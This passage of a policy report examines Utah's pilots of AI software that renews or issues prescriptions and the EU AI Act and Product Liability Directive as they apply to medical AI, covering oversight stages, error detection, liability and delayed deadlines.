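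The software's main weakness is that it has little information about the patient. Metformin can be dangerous when the kidneys fail. A doctor with the patient's chart could look up her latest kidney test, but the software relies on what she reports. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the office considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, lists improved requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot.

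Doctronic originally planned for doctors to approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, review every renewal for the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5–10% each month. The office has tightened the first step, so doctors must now approve 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, and the office must agree, before that group can advance.

### The first five months

Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information on the other 9%, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of the referrals and thought the rest were overly cautious.

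These figures come from Doctronic's own doctors and a small sample, and the method favours the software. The second doctor saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so a second review could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also send the second doctor some renewals that the first had approved.

In the remaining 3% of cases, neither doctor was satisfied. Without advance review, those renewals would have gone to a pharmacy, though they would not necessarily have hurt anyone. According to the state's slides, the risk in cases of disagreement was generally mild, and reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

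About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. It has since begun an independent review of Doctronic's data.

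Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce needless referrals, but the 91% figure applies to the cautious version, and a version that approves more borderline cases would need its own test.

### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla's software goes further than Doctronic's because it decides on a first treatment. Adults in Utah submit photographs of their face and answer questions, and the software chooses among approved creams and gels such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It can't prescribe tablets, and it must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

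Press reports of the three stages differ from the state's own description of pilots that start new treatment.

| Stage | Nolla's plan in press reports | The state's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent Utah doctors approve each prescription |
| 2 | The software prescribes alone up to the 500th patient, and a doctor reviews its decisions daily | Weekly review, after at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions across hundreds of cases |
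| 3 | A doctor reviews a weekly sample | Monthly audits of at least 10% of cases |

The state's version has stricter rules for when a company may advance, but its later reviews are less frequent. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage as covering 500 patients rather than ending with the 500th patient. The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases.

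### What the checks can detect

Suppose Nolla's software makes a harmful mistake for one patient in 1,000, and that doctors recognise every such mistake they review. The chance that none of the first 500 patients is affected is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so doctors would have only a 39% chance of seeing even one case before they moved to sampling.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | Chance of seeing it in 500 patients | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
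|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2,995 |

The early stages are good at finding common faults, such as software that often misjudges how severe acne is. Doctronic's original plan to review 1,250 patients' renewals would have a better chance, about 71%, of including at least one case of a one-in-1,000 fault.

Checking a sample of cases finds rare faults slowly. If doctors check 10% of cases, the software has to treat about 30,000 patients before they have checked 3,000, and a fault that harms one patient in 1,000 would by then have harmed about 30. At 5%, the lower end of Doctronic's range, the software would have treated about 60,000 patients and harmed about 60.

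Minimum agreement rates don't solve this. A 95% threshold over 400 cases allows 20 disagreements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set higher thresholds for Legion Health, a mental health company, which must reach more than 98% agreement over 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Even the 99% threshold allows nine disagreements, and a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests would account for about one of them.

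Doctors would miss more than these calculations suggest, because they see the same photographs and answers as the software. A woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant would pass the exclusion check, and the doctor would see nothing wrong. A doctor who reviews a prescription the next day also can't see a rash that appears two weeks later.

Reports from patients and pharmacists are a better way to find such harms. In pilots like Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors must then go back to approving every prescription. This rule works only if someone tells the company about the event. Nolla could message every patient after a month and ask what happened. If 5,000 patients replied, the chance of hearing about at least one case would be over 99%.

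Even if the state found a harm, it could not conclude that the software is worse than a doctor without also reviewing a comparable set of doctors' prescriptions.

### Who answers for an error

Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, and the office says this doctor is accountable. In the later stages, however, the software can act under a protocol that doctors have approved, so the named doctor may never see the patient or the prescription. Bagave and colleagues' objection applies strongly here, because the named doctor has little control over each decision.

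The office also says that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's signed agreement. In it, the Division, which is the licensing authority, agreed not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. A patient could still sue that doctor.

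Patients keep all their legal remedies against the company, and the office says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their user terms. This protects patients from the kind of licence that defeated the claim against the developer in *Sampson v. HeartWise*. It is still unclear whether the company is as responsible for a mistake as the doctor who signs the prescription, according to Michelle Mello in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

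According to the office, companies must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or insure themselves before they enrol a patient. Doctronic's October 2025 agreement has no insurance clause and refers only to adequate "financial resources". Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Self-insurance is a weaker guarantee if the company is young and has little money.

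### What the company reports and what patients learn

Each month Doctronic must tell the office how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what complaints users made. It must also supply a random sample of cases with personal details removed, and report any harm it learns of. The office publishes the agreements and has published summaries of Doctronic's results.

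Before the AI handles a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with generative AI and explain the "precise manner, means, and extent" of its use and sharing of their data. It must also explain how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge this notice and can ask for a human doctor at any point.

The limits on reusing data are stricter than HIPAA's. Doctronic may not sell user data obtained through the pilot or use it for advertising or other commercial purposes, even after removing identifiers. The agreement does not specify whether "commercial purposes" include training AI. Doctronic's safety plan, which is part of the agreement, describes feeding clinical outcomes back into training, so improving the renewal software appears to be allowed. Using the same data to train an unrelated product would be harder to justify.

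### Objections from doctors and pharmacists

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. Its members wrote that they learned of the agreement only after the software went live, although Doctronic's plan promised to share results with the board. They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who don't get this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

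The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory.

This addressed the call for immediate suspension better than it did the objection to the later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) focused on those phases in a joint letter to the board's chair, which objected to any system that approves renewals without a doctor's review at the time. Drug Topics (2026) quotes an objection from pharmacists that Doctronic's software can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can.

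Doctronic replies that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, so its questions may gather more information than the usual process does. It also argues that delays in renewal lead patients to stop taking their medicines, and that all but five of Utah's counties have areas with too few primary care doctors. The comparison with ordinary renewals is fair, but a clinician who renews without calling the patient usually has the patient's chart. Better access to records would therefore meet much of the doctors' objection.

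Relations have since improved. The board has set up a working group that meets the office regularly, and the state has asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. In October the state approved three pilots, including Nolla's, that could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

### Federal authority

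Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises questions about whether its software is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before launch, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. Software that analyses photographs and serves patients directly would not fit the FDA's exemption for clinical decision support.

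The office replies that its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority and that it coordinates with federal agencies. It says a licensed practitioner still issues each order because a licensed doctor's name is on the prescription. That argument is reasonable while a doctor approves each prescription, but weaker when the doctor has approved only a protocol. It also does not settle whether the software itself needs FDA authorisation.

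The same questions could arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which have similar schemes, according to Hooper Lundy. If the FDA decided that Nolla's or Doctronic's software was an unauthorised device, it could act against the company even while its agreement with Utah was in force.

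## The EU AI Act and Product Liability Directive: duties on developers and hospitals

The European Union sets developers' duties in legislation for all 27 member states, whereas Utah sets them in an agreement about one product. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts duties on the developers of high-risk medical AI and on the hospitals that use it, but EU lawmakers have postponed most of these duties until December 2027 and August 2028. Under the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), developers must compensate people injured by their defective software, even if the developers were not careless. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but only three had done so by mid-August. Claims against doctors, and most claims against hospitals, still depend on national malpractice law.

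### Which health AI is high-risk

Most medical AI becomes high-risk under the AI Act through device law. Software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent "notified body" to assess it. Notified bodies are mostly private companies that governments authorise. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs this assessment. Device makers had long asked whether the AI Act's high-risk rules applied to them on top of device law. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers the question settled since lawmakers agreed on 7 May 2026 to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

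The other route is the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes software that prioritises emergency patients, decides who is eligible for public healthcare, or sets the price of health insurance. A developer can claim an exemption for a listed system that does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but must document its reasoning and register the system.

The table applies these tests to some typical products. Regulators could disagree about the summary tool.

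| Product | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for cancer on mammograms | High-risk | It is a device that informs diagnosis |
| Insulin dose calculator | High-risk | It is a device that informs treatment |
| Emergency triage software | High-risk | It is on the list, and is often a device too |
| Record summaries for doctors who are choosing treatment | Probably high-risk | They inform treatment, if the developer intends that use |
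| AI scribe that only drafts notes | Usually not high-risk | Its purpose is administrative |
| General chatbot | Not high-risk | Its developer doesn't intend it as a medical device |

The EU has no equivalent of the FDA's exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. A tool that recommends a treatment and shows its sources can therefore avoid device rules in the United States but usually not in the EU. In both places, classification also depends on the developer's stated purpose. A company that sells record summaries as an administrative aid could argue that its product is not a device, even if hospitals buy it so that doctors can prescribe without reading the whole record.

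### What developers and hospitals must do

| Subject | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Train and test on data that is relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Feed in suitable data, where the hospital controls the input |
| Documentation | Write technical documentation for regulators and instructions for hospitals, including the system's known limits | Follow the instructions |
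| Logs | Build the system to record its operation automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can notice errors and override it | Assign trained staff who have the authority to intervene |
| After launch | Monitor performance and correct faults | Watch for problems, report them, and stop using a dangerous system |

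Developers must manage risks throughout the product's life and run a quality management system. For a medical device, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment.

The AI Act's rule on human oversight requires developers to help users stay aware of automation bias. In an AI summary of a patient's record, linking each dose to its source would probably do this better than a line telling doctors to verify every summary.

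The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is shorter than the time a patient has to sue under the Product Liability Directive, which is generally three years from when she knew or should have known of the injury, the defect and who was responsible. A hospital could therefore lawfully delete the record of what the software wrote before she sues, unless another law requires it to keep the logs for longer.

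Patients may also learn less than they expect, because the Act's disclosure rules cover only high-risk systems on its list of sensitive uses. A hospital that uses one of these systems to make or assist decisions about people must tell them so, and they have a right to an explanation of a decision. A patient sent to the back of the queue by triage software would have both rights. The diabetic woman would have neither if her hospital's summary tool was high-risk only because it was a medical device, although the GDPR and national rules on informing patients might help her.

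The Omnibus no longer requires developers and hospitals to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, but they must still support that understanding. It also lets hospitals, like developers, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias that could harm people, if other data would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards and may not pass it to anyone else. For example, a hospital could check whether a summary tool makes more dosing errors for patients from ethnic minorities, but it could send the developer only its findings, not the records.

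National authorities can fine a developer or hospital up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the high-risk duties. Each country decides whether to allow fines on public bodies, so a private clinic and a public hospital may face different consequences for the same failure.

### When a hospital builds on a general-purpose model

A hospital might build its own summary tool on a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models have had to document what each model can and can't do for those who build on it. Makers of models with freely available parameters are mostly exempt, unless the model is among the most powerful. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

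If the tool is high-risk, the hospital takes on the developer's duties, which it can't meet without information that only the model's maker has. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, requires the hospital and the maker to sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that the hospital needs. Regulators can now fine a maker that breaches this duty. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

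A hospital that adapts a finished product, such as a general chatbot, has a weaker claim to the original developer's help. The developer must share its documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that the product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the hospital with a developer's duties but no right to that help in meeting them.

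Some hospitals may avoid the high-risk duties by making their own AI tools. Device law lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without review by a notified body if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market would meet their needs. The AI Act's high-risk test for devices depends on whether the device must be independently assessed, so a tool made this way may not count as high-risk, even though it could harm patients as easily as a commercial one.

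### The postponed dates

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act because the technical standards developers were supposed to follow and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time. The amendment, known as the Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI |
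| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as emergency triage (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market are the largest gap. The high-risk duties will apply to a system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A developer that sells one copy of a summary tool in July 2028 can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements. Developers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change, but it is unclear whether every public hospital counts as a public authority.

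The exemption may matter less for tools that use language models, because developers often replace the underlying model. Regulators will have to decide whether a new model is a significant change in design. If they decide it usually isn't, a product could change almost completely and keep its exemption, but a stricter reading may lead some developers to delay safer versions to avoid the cost of compliance.

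### Device law or the AI Act

Under the Omnibus, developers of medical AI must still comply with both device law and the AI Act. MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' trade association, wanted lawmakers to put the AI requirements into device law, and Parliament supported this. The governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, insisted on keeping the two sets of rules in parallel and prevailed. Only machinery moved to the arrangement that Parliament had wanted for devices.

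MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its developer already has to prove that the software works clinically and monitor it after sale, so the association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would add work without adding a meaningful safety check. But the amended Act provides for one assessment covering both sets of requirements, and it lets developers build the AI requirements into their existing quality systems. Some duplication remains because the AI Act and medical device law each set their own requirements, and a company has to show that it meets both.

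There is little good evidence on the cost of complying with the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These figures predate the final text and are not specific to medicine, where clinical evidence is expensive. A shortage of assessment capacity could be a bigger problem than fees. Notified bodies for medical devices can assess the AI requirements under temporary powers, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. If few apply in time, developers will have to wait for assessment.

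The Omnibus offers the industry a partial concession. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify AI Act duties that it can limit because device law already protects people equally well, but it may not lower the overall level of protection.

A larger change is still under negotiation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) would simplify medical device law and move it to the part of the AI Act's annex that now includes machinery. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* calls this a "disruptive shift". Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in that part, and their developers instead follow whatever AI requirements lawmakers write into the products' own legislation.

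The effect on hospitals has received less attention. The Omnibus requires the Commission to copy the AI Act's rules on data, documentation, logs, oversight and monitoring into machinery law, but not the duties of organisations that use the machines. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, hospitals could lose their duties to follow the instructions, assign trained overseers and keep logs, unless device law or national law replaced them.

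Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 8 December 2026, EU governments agreed their own position, which would streamline the rules for AI devices and end routine five-year recertification for most products. Negotiations can begin once the full Parliament adopts its position (The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026)).

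TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, warns that the committee's exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. In *Medizinprodukte*, it welcomes some progress in the governments' position but criticises the reduction in independent checks. Its members earn money from these checks, while MedTech Europe's members pay for them.

### Liability without fault

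The AI Act sets rules and fines but does not compensate injured patients, who can instead seek compensation under the Product Liability Directive. The directive replaces a 1985 law and expressly covers software, including AI. As under strict liability in the United States, injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm, but not that the developer was careless. Covington (2025) expects the directive to lead to more claims, partly because it also covers psychological harm.

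A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For software, courts must consider factors including its ability to keep learning after release. Under the 1985 law, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under the new directive, developers remain liable for defects that arise later from their own updates, or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update, as long as the product is under their control.

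In a case involving AI, the patient's main difficulty is usually getting evidence, because the developer holds it. If the patient's claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The developer can rebut each presumption.

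Postponing the AI Act weakens these rules. A missing log or poor training data could count as a breach of mandatory safety rules, but patients can't cite a breach of duties that don't yet apply. For most medical AI, they will have to rely on device law until August 2028.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed their national laws implementing the directive by mid-August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven others, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps. The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

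A patient can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. If a country has missed the deadline for adopting the directive into national law, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a patient who loses out may be able to claim compensation from the state. The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so few injuries will fall under them at first.

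National laws will differ. Under the development risk defence, a developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany is keeping the defence, but Finland excludes it, so a company that sold the same flawed model in both countries might have to pay only the Finnish patients. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts describe "excessive difficulties" in less demanding language, which could make it easier for patients there to use the presumptions.

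### The wrong dose in Europe

Suppose the insulin injury happens in Croatia in 2027 and involves a summary tool first sold that year. The woman's best claim is against the developer. The record listed fourteen units and the software reported forty, which looks like an obvious malfunction. The developer would reply that no summary tool is perfect and that it warned doctors to verify every dose. But under the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

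The developer could also argue that the harm came from false information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish to aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the physical newspaper. The woman could answer that a summary tool's function is to report the record accurately, so a wrong number is a fault in the software itself. Her argument is better, but no court has yet tested it under the new directive.

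| Issue | United States | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software a product? | Courts disagree | Yes |
| Must she prove carelessness by the developer? | Yes, if the court treats software as a service | No |
| Does the doctor's failure to check protect the developer? | It may | No, though the developer may seek a contribution from the hospital |
| Can a licence between the developer and the hospital defeat her claim? | It did in *Sampson v. HeartWise* | No |
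| How does she get the developer's evidence? | Broad pre-trial discovery | A court order, if her claim is plausible |

The result differs most in the third and fourth rows. In Croatia, the developer would owe her full compensation even if the doctor was also at fault. She could also sue the maker of the language model if a defect in the model made the summary tool defective.

An injured patient has some advantages in the United States, where discovery usually reaches more documents and juries can award much larger sums. European awards tend to be smaller, partly because public health systems pay for much of the patient's later care.

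A hospital that builds its own AI tool could be in a worse position than one that buys it. The Product Liability Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes an organisation that develops a product for its own use, so the hospital might be liable without fault. A public hospital could argue that it didn't put the tool into service as a commercial activity.

### Doctors, hospitals and the withdrawn proposal

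A patient's claims against the doctor and the hospital would follow national law, which varies widely. German courts can presume a treatment error when the harm came from a risk that the hospital could fully control, such as faulty equipment, but it is unclear whether they would count a language model as such a risk. Sweden's patient insurance compensates many avoidable injuries without asking who was negligent. In France, public hospitals have been liable without fault for defective equipment. The Court of Justice accepted that rule in 2011, in the case of a 13-year-old boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery.

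The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, would have made some of these claims easier. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered developers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and could have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it did not foresee Parliament and the national governments agreeing on it. Technology companies had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough. The withdrawal also fitted the Commission's wider effort to reduce regulation. Axel Voss, the German member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that dropping it would leave legal uncertainty and benefit large technology companies.

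The withdrawn directive would probably not have helped the diabetic woman much. Its preamble said it did not need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice, as most clinical AI does. It would have mattered more for software that acts without a doctor, such as the systems Utah is testing.

### Delay and general chatbots

Consumer and digital rights groups opposed postponing the high-risk duties because hospitals are buying these systems now. For medical AI, the objection is stronger than the one-year delay suggests, because a system that enters the market before August 2028 may stay outside the rules for years, and patients won't be able to tell which rules their hospital's software had to meet. Postponement is more justified for developers, who can't easily prove compliance with unfinished standards.

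The new dates don't affect the gap in the rules for general chatbots. A person in Lisbon who asks one about chest pain gets none of the high-risk protections, because the developer has not sold it as a medical device. The developer must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and the maker of the underlying model has its own duties, but nobody has to test the product as a source of medical advice. OpenAI excluded the EU when it launched ChatGPT Health, but Europeans can still type their test results into ordinary ChatGPT.

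The Product Liability Directive fills part of this gap because it applies to software whether or not it is high-risk. A user injured by a chatbot's advice could claim against the developer without proving fault, and the developer could not exclude its liability in the terms of use. The user would have difficulty showing that the chatbot was defective, however. The insulin summary can be checked against the record, but with a chatbot the court would have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from a product that gives medical advice while its developer says it is not for diagnosis or treatment.
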